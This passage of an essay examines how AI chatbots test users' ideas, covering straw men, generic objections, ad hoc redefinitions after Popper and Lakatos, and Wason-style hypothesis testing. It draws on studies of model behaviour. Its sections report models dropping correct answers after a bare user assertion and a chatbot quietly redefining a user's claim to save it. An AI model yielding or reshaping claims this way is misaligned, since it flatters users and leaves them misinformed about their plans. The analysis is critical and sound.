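Each of these moves is sometimes legitimate. Aikin and Casey point out that a weak argument may have many believers, and that refuting it first can improve the discussion that follows. They think such moves become fallacies when the critic uses them to end a discussion too early or to make an opponent look incompetent. They had hostile critics in mind, but an eager assistant can also end a discussion too early by refuting a weak objection and congratulating the user on surviving it.

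They also describe the opposite error, the iron man, in which someone replaces a poor argument with a better one. In a television interview, Lesley Stahl asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor about Ronald Reagan's tax increases, and Cantor denied that Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates were much lower when Reagan left office than when he arrived. That claim was easier to defend than Cantor's, and it made Stahl's accurate point look like an error. A chatbot can do the same for a user by criticising a better version of her plan than the one she described. The verdict may be fair, but it applies to her plan only if she adopts the improvements.

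Aikin and Casey (2017), in *Straw man*, argue that nobody can detect a misrepresentation without knowing the correct representation. The user knows best what she meant, so she should be well placed to notice one. But Stevens (2021), in *Fooling the Victim*, challenges the assumption that a straw man can't fool the person it misrepresents. That assumption looks especially doubtful for new ideas. If the manager typed one hasty sentence and the chatbot restated it as three tidy ones, she may believe the tidy version is what she meant all along.

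### Do models keep a position intact?

A critic that misstates a position will attack the wrong thing, however well it reasons. *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models preserve a position when they write it up and read it back. It used 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and five positions on each, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". A model wrote an argument of up to 100 words for a given position. The same model, with no memory of writing it, then read the argument and chose which of the five positions it expressed. The researchers repeated this 100 times for every position on every proposition.

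The nine models recovered the original position 44% to 69% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. GPT-5.4 scored 59%. It recovered strong agreement and strong disagreement at least 98% of the time, but plain agreement 15% of the time and plain disagreement 14%. In about four fifths of its errors, it mistook plain agreement for strong agreement or plain disagreement for strong disagreement.

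If the manager thinks a four-day week would probably help and the model exaggerates this to "certainly", the exaggerated claim will be easier to refute, but refuting it won't test what she believes. GPT-5.4 improved to 78% when the researchers asked it to check its work as an impartial reviewer would and gave it more computation for reasoning, but exaggeration was still its most common error.

Liu and colleagues also asked nine people to read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether "the use of AI should be abandoned". When the model's task was to agree, most readers thought all 20 of its arguments disagreed, so it had argued for the wrong side. When its task was to disagree moderately, the readers did not rate the arguments as strong disagreement, but GPT-5.4 consistently did. The fault can therefore arise when the model writes an argument or when it rates one, but this test can't show how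 often, because it used only one proposition, which was about AI. The main experiment is also harder than an ordinary conversation in one respect, because the models had only a label to work from, whereas a user can explain what she means.

*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models resist ten fallacies, including the straw man and equivocation, in which a word changes meaning partway through an argument. The study started with 1,952 factual questions and used AI agents to write fallacious arguments for a wrong answer to each. A model first had to answer the question correctly and resist a bare statement of the wrong answer. It then faced up to three rounds of fallacious argument, and the study measured how often it got through them without switching to the wrong answer.

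The table gives the results for three of the six models on one of the four sets of questions.

| Model | Resisted straw men | Resisted equivocation | Average for all ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46% | 19% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 61% | 65% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 92% | 90% |

These models are old, and they differ too much from one another to safely predict how current ones would do. The arguments also mixed real facts with invented ones, so a model that was persuaded may have been misled by the false evidence rather than the fallacy. Still, the arguments for all ten fallacies used the same kind of mixture, so Llama's unusual weakness against equivocation is probably related to the form of the argument.

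No known study measures how often models' objections to users' own ideas are straw men. Shen and colleagues tested whether models fall for straw men that somebody else wrote, and Liu and colleagues tested whether models preserve a position when they aren't trying to criticise it. To measure this, researchers would have to record what each user believed before the conversation and compare it with what the model attacked.

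### Objections that fit any idea

Some objections describe the user's position correctly but would apply equally well to almost any other. "Correlation is not causation" applies to every idea that rests on a comparison between groups, and "more data is needed" applies to nearly every idea. Sound and flawed ideas fare equally well against such objections, so they don't help the user find out whether an idea is sound.

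A generic objection can become a real test if the critic makes it specific. Suppose the manager has read that companies with a four-day week produce more per employee. A chatbot could reply only that correlation is not causation, or it could suggest that companies able to shorten their week were already unusually productive. If so, their output per employee should have been high before they changed their hours, and the manager can look up the earlier figures. Similarly, the objection that more data is needed becomes more useful if the critic says which data. For example, if the worry is that staff work harder only while the arrangement is new, data from the sixth month of a trial would help the manager more than data from a second team.

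Some evidence suggests that models lean towards general points. Kim and colleagues compared essays by people, including 1,039 from *New York Times* debates, with essays on the same public questions by models from five companies. They used another model to extract each essay's main argument and judge which arguments substantially overlapped. Within a debate, 65% of the human writers' main arguments were unique. The researchers chose one representative argument per model, and only 3% of these were unique. On whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this. Others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of hygiene differ between cultures.

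The models' supporting points were alike too. Among essays that made the same main argument, 41% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9% of the models'. People more often cited a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, or a concrete measure, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic. Models more often wrote that "research indicates" something or appealed to a broad principle. Kim and colleagues describe these general frameworks as "hard to falsify".

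The most common objection to a plan may also be the best one. But models from different companies overlap so much that a user who consults several may get much the same objections from each. Asking for variety helped only partly. When the researchers told each model to make its essays as different as possible, a typical model produced about half of the distinct main arguments that people had made, and all five models together produced 74%. Together they found 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those that a single person had made. A user needs more help with the rare objections, because she is more likely to have thought of the common ones herself.

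These were opinion essays, and a model may be more specific when it criticises a particular plan. Models may also have a narrow range when they answer criticism. Gajewska and colleagues had five models write replies to attacks on a candidate's character, using 97 exchanges from US presidential debates. The human candidates answered with evidence or a denial 59% of the time and often attacked the opponent's character in return. Most of the models kept almost entirely to logical defences. The researchers see this as a limitation and attribute it to safety training, but a user who wants to test her idea doesn't need the chatbot to insult her critics.

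### Alternatives that were never at risk

A critic can also make an idea look well tested by rejecting its rivals. This is a respectable method, because when there are only a few possible explanations, ruling out all but one shows that the remaining one is true. The support it gives the idea depends on how probable the rivals were to begin with.

Suppose the manager is 50% confident that a four-day week would raise output modestly. She gives 48% to the serious alternative, that output would stay the same or fall somewhat. The last 2% covers everything else, such as the theories that staff would do all their present work in half the time, that they would stop working altogether, or that customers would cease to report faults. The chatbot now disproves every theory in that last group. If p is the probability of the idea beforehand and r is the joint probability of the rivals that have gone,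 the new probability is

p / (1 − r)

which in this case is 0.50 / 0.98, or about 51%. The idea has gained one percentage point, and the serious alternative has risen from 48% to 49%. The odds between the two are exactly what they were before.

The length of the list makes no difference. If a hundred rivals have a combined probability of 2%, disproving all of them still raises the idea's probability from 50% to 51%.

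| Rivals disproved | Joint probability beforehand | Confidence in the idea afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 absurd ones | 2% | 51% |
| 100 absurd ones | 2% | 51% |
| 1 minor one | 10% | 56% |
| 1 serious one | 30% | 71% |

These figures assume that the rivals don't overlap and that the critic has disproved them. If the critic has only made them less likely, the idea gains even less. To raise her confidence from 50% to 75%, the manager would have to eliminate rivals that together had a one in three chance of being true. An honest attempt would be risky, since one of the rivals might turn out to be right.

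A long list of rejected alternatives looks thorough because people tend to count the alternatives without considering how plausible each one is. Such a list is also easy to write, since absurd theories take little effort to invent or refute. Testing the serious alternative requires figures that the manager may not have.

A writer can use the phrase "rather than" to dismiss a rival idea in half a sentence. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, October 2026) compared how often the phrase appeared in 4,744 papers from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026, all on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. The phrase became about seven times as common, rising from 0.13 to 0.99 uses per 1,000 words. The study also gave a GPT-6 model the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers and had it write the rest. The model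 used the phrase about twice per 1,000 words, compared with about once every 9,000 words in the original papers.

"Rather than" has many honest uses, so the researchers also looked at the alternatives that writers rejected. They called an alternative a straw man if it was "something no competent author in the field would seriously adopt or defend". In their instructions, they listed three typical forms: an absolute claim, such as guaranteeing correct output on every input; an error or a cheat, such as reporting only the best of many runs; and a naive simplification that nobody uses, such as picking answers at random. One real example is "this is counted rather than assumed", since no author would admit to assuming a count.

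Four NLP researchers applied this definition to 151 sentences, 30 in a trial run and 121 in the main test. Individually, they found 42, 7, 40 and 12 straw men. Agreement between pairs of researchers ranged from 0.10 to 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-6 models agreed with the researchers no better than the researchers agreed with each other.

The counts don't measure how common straw men are in NLP papers, because the researchers deliberately included every sentence in one batch from 2026 that had annoyed one of the annotators. They did this to test whether annoying sentences were more likely to reject straw men. On average, the other three annotators saw a straw man in 28% of the sentences that had annoyed that annotator and in 12% of those that had not.

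Applying the arithmetic requires knowing how plausible each rival was, so the coders' disagreement is a problem. The coders were researchers judging sentences from their own field, with the surrounding text in front of them. A user reading a chatbot's list of rejected theories in an unfamiliar field will usually find it harder to tell which ones anyone took seriously.

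## When does a reply save an idea only by changing it?

An objection can address exactly what the user believes and still fail to test it, because the reply changes the idea. This happened when the manager's chatbot replaced "output" with "meaningful output". But people also improve their ideas by changing them in response to criticism, so a user needs some way to tell whether a change improves the idea or only protects it from the objection.

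### Popper's rules against evasion

Popper accepted that a determined defender can save any theory from any observation. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he describes four ways to do it, which he calls conventionalist stratagems. (Conventionalist philosophers regarded the laws of nature as human conventions that no observation could refute.) A defender can add an extra hypothesis, change a definition, cast doubt on the experimenter, or cast doubt on the theorist who thinks the theory can't explain the result. If the four-day team finishes less work, the manager could blame an unusually difficult quarter, redefine output, claim that whoever counted the features was biased, or say that a cleverer economist would see how the result fits her theory.

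Logic doesn't exclude any of these moves. Alan Forrester points out in *Popper vs Conventionalism* (2017) that Popper conceded this to his critics in his first book. Popper answered that scientists have to decide not to protect their theories this way, and he proposed a rule for each stratagem. They may add a hypothesis if it makes the whole theory more testable. They may change a definition if that is useful, but must then examine the result as if it were a new theory. They should accept a repeatable experiment or answer it with another experiment, and they can ignore a bare promise that someone will eventually find the missing explanation.

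Popper allowed some exceptions. He saw no harm in dismissing a measurement as an error if nobody could repeat it, and he didn't think a few stray results could refute a theory. By this standard, the manager may discount one bad week when half her team had flu.

### The polyhedron that wasn't a polyhedron

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, follows a redefinition step by step. The work is a dialogue in an imaginary classroom, and its footnotes show that real mathematicians, mostly in the nineteenth century, made many of the same moves. The class is discussing polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids. Leonhard Euler had noticed that if V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

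V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The conjecture is that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2 for every polyhedron.

The teacher offers a three-step proof that treats the polyhedron's surface as if it were thin rubber. The first step is to cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. The second is to draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same. The third is to remove the triangles one at a time, in an order that keeps V − E + F the same, until only one remains. That triangle has three corners, three edges and one face, so V − E + F is 1, and adding back the face cut out at the start makes it 2.

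A student then describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside. This has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the total is 4. Another student, Delta, replies that it isn't a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface and this is two surfaces. His classmate answers with two pyramids that share one edge, which form a single surface with a total of 3. Delta says he meant surfaces in which exactly two faces meet at every edge. When the class reaches a picture frame, with a total of 0, Delta adds a condition about how a plane cuts through the shape.

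Lakatos calls this method monster-barring, because Delta dismisses each counterexample as a monster that doesn't count. Delta's classmate Alpha suggests he might as well define a polyhedron as any shape for which V − E + F = 2. No counterexample could then refute the conjecture, but we would learn nothing about shapes from it. Alpha also complains that Delta's concept of a polyhedron "seems to have as many 'hidden' clauses as there are counterexamples".

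A student called Rho reinterprets the evidence instead. One counterexample is a spiky solid with 12 corners, 30 edges and 12 star-shaped faces, for which the formula gives −6. Rho counts the same solid as 60 triangles with 90 edges and 32 corners, which gives 2. Lakatos notes that the French mathematician Louis Poinsot reported in 1809 that the formula failed for this solid, but by 1858 claimed that it held for every polyhedron, including star-shaped ones. Both ways of counting are defensible, and Rho's mistake is to accept only the one that gives the answer he wants.

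Unlike Delta, Beta admits that the counterexamples are genuine, and he limits the conjecture to polyhedra without cavities, tunnels or "multiple structure". Lakatos calls this exception-barring. The teacher prefers it to monster-barring but asks how Beta knows that his list of exceptions is complete. Beta then retreats to the safer-looking claim that the formula holds for convex polyhedra, the ones without dents. This excludes many dented shapes that obey the formula, and it doesn't explain why the picture frame violates it.

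The teacher's own method is to ask which step of the proof the counterexample breaks. The picture frame breaks the first, because its surface won't stretch flat after losing a face. He therefore turns that step, or lemma, into a condition: the formula holds for "simple" polyhedra, whose surfaces do stretch flat. Lakatos calls this lemma-incorporation. This one condition excludes the picture frame, the hollow cube and the joined pyramids, so the teacher doesn't have to list them as exceptions.

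The class soon refutes the improved conjecture too. A small cube standing on a larger one is simple, but it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces is 3. The second step fails this time because the top of the larger cube is now a square ring around the smaller one, and a single new edge across a ring doesn't divide it in two. The teacher adds the condition that any new edge across a face must divide it. With each refutation, the students learn more about why the formula works where it does.

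The teacher is also open about his changes. When a student finds a flaw in the third step, he says that he could save face, but that honesty prevents him from making "surreptitious changes in my position by sentences starting with 'I meant'". The chatbot made that kind of change with its remark about meaningful output.

### Scotsmen and castles

The philosopher Antony Flew described the best-known everyday version of monster-barring. A Scotsman reads about a shocking crime in England and says that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day he reads about a worse crime by a man from Aberdeen and concludes that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing.

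A related move is to switch between two claims, defending the weaker one when challenged and then returning to the stronger one. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named it the motte-and-bailey, after a type of medieval castle where people lived in a pleasant yard, the bailey, and retreated to a fortified mound, the motte, when attacked. The manager would be doing this if she claimed that a four-day week raises output, defended only the claim that rest is important, and then put the claim about output in her proposal to the board.

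### Neptune and Vulcan

The teacher could justify his new condition by pointing to the proof, but someone who changes a claim about the world needs a new prediction. The revised claim must rule out something the old one allowed, and people must be able to check this without relying on the result that prompted the change. The defender must also state the revised claim openly, or critics will keep testing the old one.

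Astronomers made such a repair in the 1840s. Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory implied for a solar system with seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier, working separately, kept Newton's laws and proposed that an eighth planet was pulling Uranus off course. As Worrall (2003) explains in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, they introduced the planet to remove the conflict, so the change was ad hoc in the plain sense. But it also implied the new planet's approximate mass and orbit. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin searched near the position Le Verrier had calculated and found Neptune within a degree of it.

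Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury, whose orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. In 1859, he proposed that an unseen planet, or a group of smaller bodies, was circling even closer to the sun. People called the planet Vulcan. Several observers reported seeing it, but astronomers searched for it during eclipses for decades without confirming the sightings. In 1915, Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity accounted for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

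Both proposals were reasonable when Le Verrier made them, and the success of the first supported the second. In both cases, a search could fail to find the planet. The Vulcan proposal would have become a rescue if its defenders had responded to each failed search by claiming that the planet was smaller, darker or better hidden.

Lakatos later applied this distinction to series of theories, which he called research programmes. A programme is progressive if its changes lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be correct. It is degenerating if its changes only explain awkward results after the fact. Mayer (2012) describes a degenerating programme as moving from one escape to the next: if it isn't A, it must be B, and if it isn't B, perhaps it is C.

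Abandoning a theory at its first failure would often be a mistake. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper recognised that scientists can keep a theory despite failed predictions when no rival predicts better. Astronomers had little reason to give up Newton's theory over its inaccurate prediction of Mercury's orbit until Einstein offered a better theory.

### In defence of ad hoc changes

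Some philosophers think a strict ban on ad hoc changes would harm science. Paul Feyerabend argued that new theories need ad hoc protection until scientists have developed the methods to test them. In 1930, for example, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed a new particle, the neutrino, to explain why energy seemed to disappear in a type of radioactive decay, and he worried that nobody would ever detect it. Physicists detected it in 1956.

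A narrowed definition can also be fruitful. According to *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), the polyhedra that obey Euler's formula turned out to be a class worth distinguishing, namely those whose surfaces can deform into a sphere without tearing. The students noticed this class only because of the counterexamples.

Critics also doubt that anyone can say exactly when a change adds content. Popper offered several definitions, and the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed that they fail even for Neptune. If a theory's content is everything it implies, the astronomy that included Neptune had more content than the old astronomy only if it implied everything the old one did and more. But the old one implied that there were seven planets and the new one that there were eight, so neither implied everything the other did. Popper also tried measuring content as one minus a theory's probability,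 but he believed that every universal theory has a probability of zero, so they would all have the same content.

Even Popper misjudged his stock example of a bad ad hoc hypothesis. Physicists had failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, and two of them suggested that moving objects contract by just enough to hide it. Popper wrote that this suggestion had no testable consequences, but Grünbaum showed that it did.

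Worrall agrees that Popper's definitions fail but thinks the idea behind them is worth saving. According to Galileo's law, a falling object accelerates at a constant rate. Under Newton's theory, the acceleration increases slightly as the object nears the ground, which contradicts Galileo's law, but the difference is too small to detect by dropping things from a tower. Newton's theory therefore reproduces Galileo's successes almost exactly, and it adds predictions about planets that Galileo's law doesn't make. Worrall thinks this is enough to say that Newton's theory has more content.

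A dispute in physics shows why a degenerating idea may deserve patience. Experiments on pairs of distant particles conflict with a set of assumptions that most physicists find natural. Supporters of superdeterminism reject one of these, that the choice of measurement is independent of the particles' hidden properties. Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, reports that the creators of two superdeterministic models admit the models make no new predictions. He considers the rival view more promising at present, but suggests that superdeterminism could become progressive if its supporters allowed for partial dependence between the two and measured its size.

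These arguments count against forbidding people to change an idea in response to an objection. They don't support a new version with no consequences that anyone could check. Pauli could keep the neutrino hypothesis while he waited for a way to detect the particle, but until then he couldn't count the hypothesis's survival as evidence that the particle existed.

### Recording what the claim forbids

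According to *Falsifiability*, a theory asserts only that the observations it rules out won't occur, not that the ones it permits will. A user can therefore track how her idea changes by writing down which results it still rules out after each reply.

Suppose the manager first claims that a four-day week raises a team's output within three months. She gives the chatbot three objections, each based on an invented trial, and asks it to defend her idea.

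She first objects that output fell by 15% at another company. The chatbot replies that "output" really means output per hour. Because the staff worked 80% of their former hours, output per hour rose by about 6%.

She then finds a company where output fell by 25%, so output per hour fell too. The chatbot replies that staff there answered emails on their day off, so it wasn't a true four-day week.

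At a third company, nobody could log in on the fifth day, and output still fell by 25%. The chatbot replies that the benefits appear once a team has fully adjusted, and that this team evidently hadn't.

| Stage | Claim | Results it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | A four-day week raises output within three months | Output stays level or falls |
| After the first reply | It raises output per hour within three months | Output falls by 20% or more |
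| After the second reply | A true four-day week raises output per hour within three months | Output falls by 20% or more in a team that the defender accepts as a true case |
| After the third reply | A true four-day week raises output per hour once the team has adjusted | None |

Each reply sounds reasonable on its own, and the first is correct about output per hour. But the manager wanted to know how much work her team would finish, and after that reply the claim could hold even if the team finished nearly a fifth less. No result could count against the final version, because the only sign that a team has adjusted is that its output per hour has risen.

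The second and third replies could have been repairs. If emails were the problem, staff at the second company who ignored them should have done better than the others, and the manager could ask for those figures. If teams need time to adjust, the chatbot could have said that output per hour would rise by the ninth month.

Lakatos's teacher would have used the first objection to look for a weak step in the manager's argument. One candidate is the step from fewer errors to higher output, which fails for a team that spends little time correcting errors. So the manager might restate her claim to say that a four-day week raises output in teams that spend at least half their time correcting errors, and lowers it in teams that spend less than a day a week on them. The new claim rules out higher output in the second group, which her original claim allowed. If she then finds that her own team spends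 only two hours a week on errors, the repaired claim would count against her plan.

Researchers can also end up with a claim that no result could contradict. Surprisal theory, from the psychology of reading, holds that a word is harder to process the less predictable it is, according to some language model. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (Cotterell, 2026) proves that for almost any pattern of difficulty, there is a language model that fits it. The model makes each word's probability proportional to e^−d, where d is the word's difficulty. If two possible next words have difficulties of 1 and 3, their probabilities are about 88% and 12%. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 0.13 for the first word and 2.13 for the second. The surprisals differ by 2, as the difficulties do, which is what the theory requires, and the same method would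 produce a match for any other pair of difficulties.

For years, an unstated assumption prevented this. Researchers used models trained to predict ordinary text, which implied that models better at predicting text should also better predict reading difficulty. That implication was testable, and recent studies suggest it is false, since the largest models predict reading times less well than smaller ones. Cotterell proposes choosing the model on independent grounds, such as the limits of human memory, so that some results would again count against the theory.

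### When the critic gives way

The user can also save her idea by getting the critic to drop the objection. Two studies measured how readily models abandon a correct judgement in this way.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic, then challenged each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model. In roughly half of the cases, the first answer was right and the challenge wrong, and in the rest the reverse was true. They also varied the challenge's wording. In a separate condition, the model saw both answers side by side and chose between them, with no user taking a side.

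The table gives averages for the eight models. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how confident a user who starts at 50% should be that the challenge is right after the model accepts it.

| Form of the challenge | Model gives up a correct answer | Model gives up a wrong answer | Confidence in the challenge afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer should be X" | 76% | 93% | 55% |
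| Full reasoning for X | 45% | 66% | 59% |
| X alone, with a formal request to assess it | 16% | 32% | 66% |
| Both answers side by side | 31% | 56% | 64% |

Neither the first nor the third challenge gives any reasons, yet the casual assertion made models abandon a correct answer almost five times as often as the other did. It persuaded models nearly as often when the user was wrong as when she was right, so a model's agreement was very weak evidence that she was right. If a chatbot drops an objection after the manager types "that won't be a problem", she has learned almost nothing about whether it will be a problem.

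In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to test the effect of arguments without social pressure. They had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to 2,052 questions in 57 subjects. In a new session, each model answered the questions normally. When a model answered correctly, the researchers showed it an argument it had written for a wrong answer, without saying who had written it, and asked again.

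The most stable model, Qwen3.5-35B, gave up 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B gave up 97.3%. Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised this rate for all seven models, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Averaged across the models, the rate was 20.9% for elementary mathematics and 80.8% for moral disputes. The researchers suspect that plausible counterarguments are easier to construct where answers depend on interpretation. If so, models may be especially likely to drop objections to the kinds of plans and theories that people bring to them.

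Nikeghbal and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the models they tested, and stronger models have come out since, so the exact rates may not apply to current chatbots. They also tested only correct answers, although a good critic should change its mind when it is wrong. They mention a benchmark by Saadat and Nemzer (2026) that separates justified changes of mind from unjustified ones.

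When a chatbot stops pressing an objection, the user has to work out whether the objection has been answered or only withdrawn. Suppose a chatbot objects to a manager's idea because an important client insists on a meeting every weekday. If she replies that clients are usually flexible and the chatbot says "good point", it has withdrawn the objection, but the client may still insist. If she replies that the contract requires only one meeting a week, and it does, she has answered the objection, even if the chatbot refuses to accept her answer.

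Neither study measured how often models save an idea by redefining it. Both counted changed answers, as did most of the earlier work they review. Kim and Khashabi remark that the models in their logs seldom apologised and would instead "warp or discard" their original reasoning to match the user's challenge, but they didn't count how often. Multiple-choice questions are poorly suited to measuring this because the options stay fixed whatever the model writes. A direct measurement would start with open-ended claims, list the results each one rules out, and count how many it still rules out after the model has defended it.

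## Do models look for evidence against a hypothesis?

A critic can leave an idea unchanged and still fail to test it, by checking only cases where it would seem to hold even if it were false. An experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960 shows how easily this happens. He told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind and asked them to discover it. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each one fitted. His rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Researchers have since used the game to study people working with a chatbot and models playing alone.

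Suppose a player guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two". An invented game might go like this:

| Turn | Numbers proposed | Do they fit the player's guess? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 10, 12 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 20, 22, 24 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 100, 102, 104 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | No | Yes |

The first three answers would have been yes whether the rule was the player's guess or just increasing numbers, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1, even though the player may feel certain by then. On the fourth turn, the player tries numbers that don't fit the guess. The answer is still yes, so the guess is wrong.

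The first three turns are positive tests, which check cases that should fit if the current hypothesis is right, and the fourth is a negative test, which checks a case that should not. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) recounts that six of Wason's 29 participants announced the correct rule on their first try, and 21 got there eventually. Those six averaged 1.79 negative tests for every positive one, compared with 0.24 for the people whose first announcement was wrong. Psychologists traditionally saw such results as a sign of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

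### When a positive test is the better one

In 1987, the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha showed that this reading was too simple, because whether a test can refute a guess depends on how the guess is wrong. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) sets out the cases. In the table, the guess is always "even numbers that go up by two", and only the true rule changes.

| True rule | What is wrong with the guess | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
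|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | None | 1, 2, 3 (answer: yes) |
| Single-digit even numbers that go up by two | Too broad | 8, 10, 12 (answer: no) | None |
| Increasing single-digit numbers | Too narrow in one way and too broad in another | 8, 10, 12 (answer: no) | 1, 2, 3 (answer: yes) |

Wason's game belongs in the top row, which is why positive tests could not show his participants that their guesses were wrong. If the guess is too broad, negative tests are useless, because any set outside the guess is also outside the true rule and the answer is always the no that the player expects. A negative test can also fail to expose a guess that is too narrow. The numbers 6, 4, 2 lie outside both the guess and Wason's rule, so the answer is no and the guess is not refuted.

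When a guess includes some wrong cases and misses some right ones, a positive test may be far more likely to expose it than a negative one. Suppose a manager at a company with 1,000 teams lists ten that she thinks would produce more in a four-day week. Ten teams would, but only five of them are on her list. Trying the shorter week with a random team from her list gives her a 50% chance of discovering a mistake, compared with about 0.5% for a random team from the other 990.

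The three-month trial that the chatbot proposed for the software team is also a positive test. The manager expects output to rise there, and her idea fails if it doesn't. She would need a negative test if she believed that only software teams benefit, because she could discover that mistake only by trying a four-day week elsewhere, such as in the accounts department. So "try to disconfirm my idea" is incomplete advice, because a critic first has to ask how the idea might be wrong and then choose a test that would come out differently if it were.

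### Forty-five chances to find a rule

Jhaveri and colleagues had language models play a version of Wason's game with 16 hidden rules. Each of the 80 games began with three numbers that fitted four different rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For example, −9, 55, −71 are all odd, have the largest number in the middle, include both positive and negative numbers, and contain a multiple of three. On each of 45 turns, the model stated its current guess and proposed three more numbers. A program reported whether these numbers fitted the hidden rule, but not whether the guess was right. The researchers counted a game as solved if any of the model's guesses was right.

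To classify each test as positive or negative, the researchers had another model turn the guess into a short computer program, then ran the program on the proposed numbers to see whether they fitted the guess. One researcher checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

The study describes eleven models, but three of them appear twice, with and without a mode in which the model writes out extended reasoning before it answers. With ordinary instructions, all eleven made more positive tests than negative. The ratio of negative to positive tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, well below the 1.79 of Wason's most successful participants. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest model, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 78% with special instructions.

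GPT-4o solved nine of the 80 games, all with its opening guess, before it had tested anything. In each of the other 71 games, it had 45 tests and never found the rule, so it would have solved just as many games without testing.

Models that made a higher proportion of negative tests tended to solve more games. But reasoning mode raised success even though the proportion of negative tests fell for the three models that played both with and without it.

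| Model | Success without reasoning | Negative tests per positive test | Success with reasoning | Negative tests per positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |

Reasoning presumably helped these models draw better conclusions from the answers they got, but it did not make them ask questions more likely to prove their hypotheses wrong. A user who turns on a chatbot's reasoning mode may therefore get a better interpretation of the evidence without a more rigorous test of their idea.

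Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two sets of instructions that psychologists had developed for human players. In Think-in-Opposites, the player is told to pick a feature of an example and test numbers with the opposite feature. For instance, if the last two numbers are equal, the player should try a set in which they differ. In Dual-Goal, the player is told to find two rules, one for the sets that fit, called DAX, and one for the sets that don't, called MED.

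With reasoning switched on, the two prompts raised average success from 42% to 56% (55% for Think-in-Opposites and 57% for Dual-Goal). Without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised it from 19% to 25%, but Dual-Goal lowered it to 13%. Dual-Goal improved results in reasoning mode without telling the model to refute anything. It gives the model a reason to find out about the sets that don't fit. *Falsification, Not Exposure* found no separable gain from Popper's vocabulary in its coding experiments, so a concrete procedure may matter more than an instruction to be critical.

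Training can also make the habit last without the prompt. After the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on tests it had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, it solved 64% of the games with ordinary instructions, up from 41%. Training the smaller Qwen3-8B in the same way helped it with competition mathematics. When it was told that an answer was wrong and given up to five more attempts, it solved 60% of one set of problems, compared with 33% before the training.

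Klayman and Ha's objection applies to some of these games. In one, the hidden rule was that all three numbers are cubes, and −27, 0, 1 was one of the starting sets. The guess "at least one cube" is too broad, and the positive test 8, 9, 10 refutes it. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection but followed Wason's method because most of their rules were broad.

They also ran an easier version, in which models received a list of equally likely rules and could run only four tests. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio of negative to positive tests for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, but the success rate stayed at 79% for one model and rose only from 77% to 79% for the other. The researchers suggest that the game was too easy for the strategy to matter much.

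### A game in which the first guess is too narrow

To avoid this ambiguity, Bertolazzi and colleagues used categories instead of numbers in their games. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The hidden category might be "animal", while all three starting examples come from a smaller category within it, such as "vertebrate", which makes narrow guesses look plausible. If the guess is narrower than the hidden category, every positive test gets a yes, and only something outside the guess can refute it. A player who suspects "vertebrate" could check by trying a wasp, a crab and a worm.

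Twelve models played 100 such games, with up to 20 turns in each. GPT-5.2-Chat solved the most, 75%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. GPT-5 nano solved 12%. Models with a larger share of positive tests generally solved fewer games (correlation −0.78). Of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, 27% were positive, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without extended reasoning.

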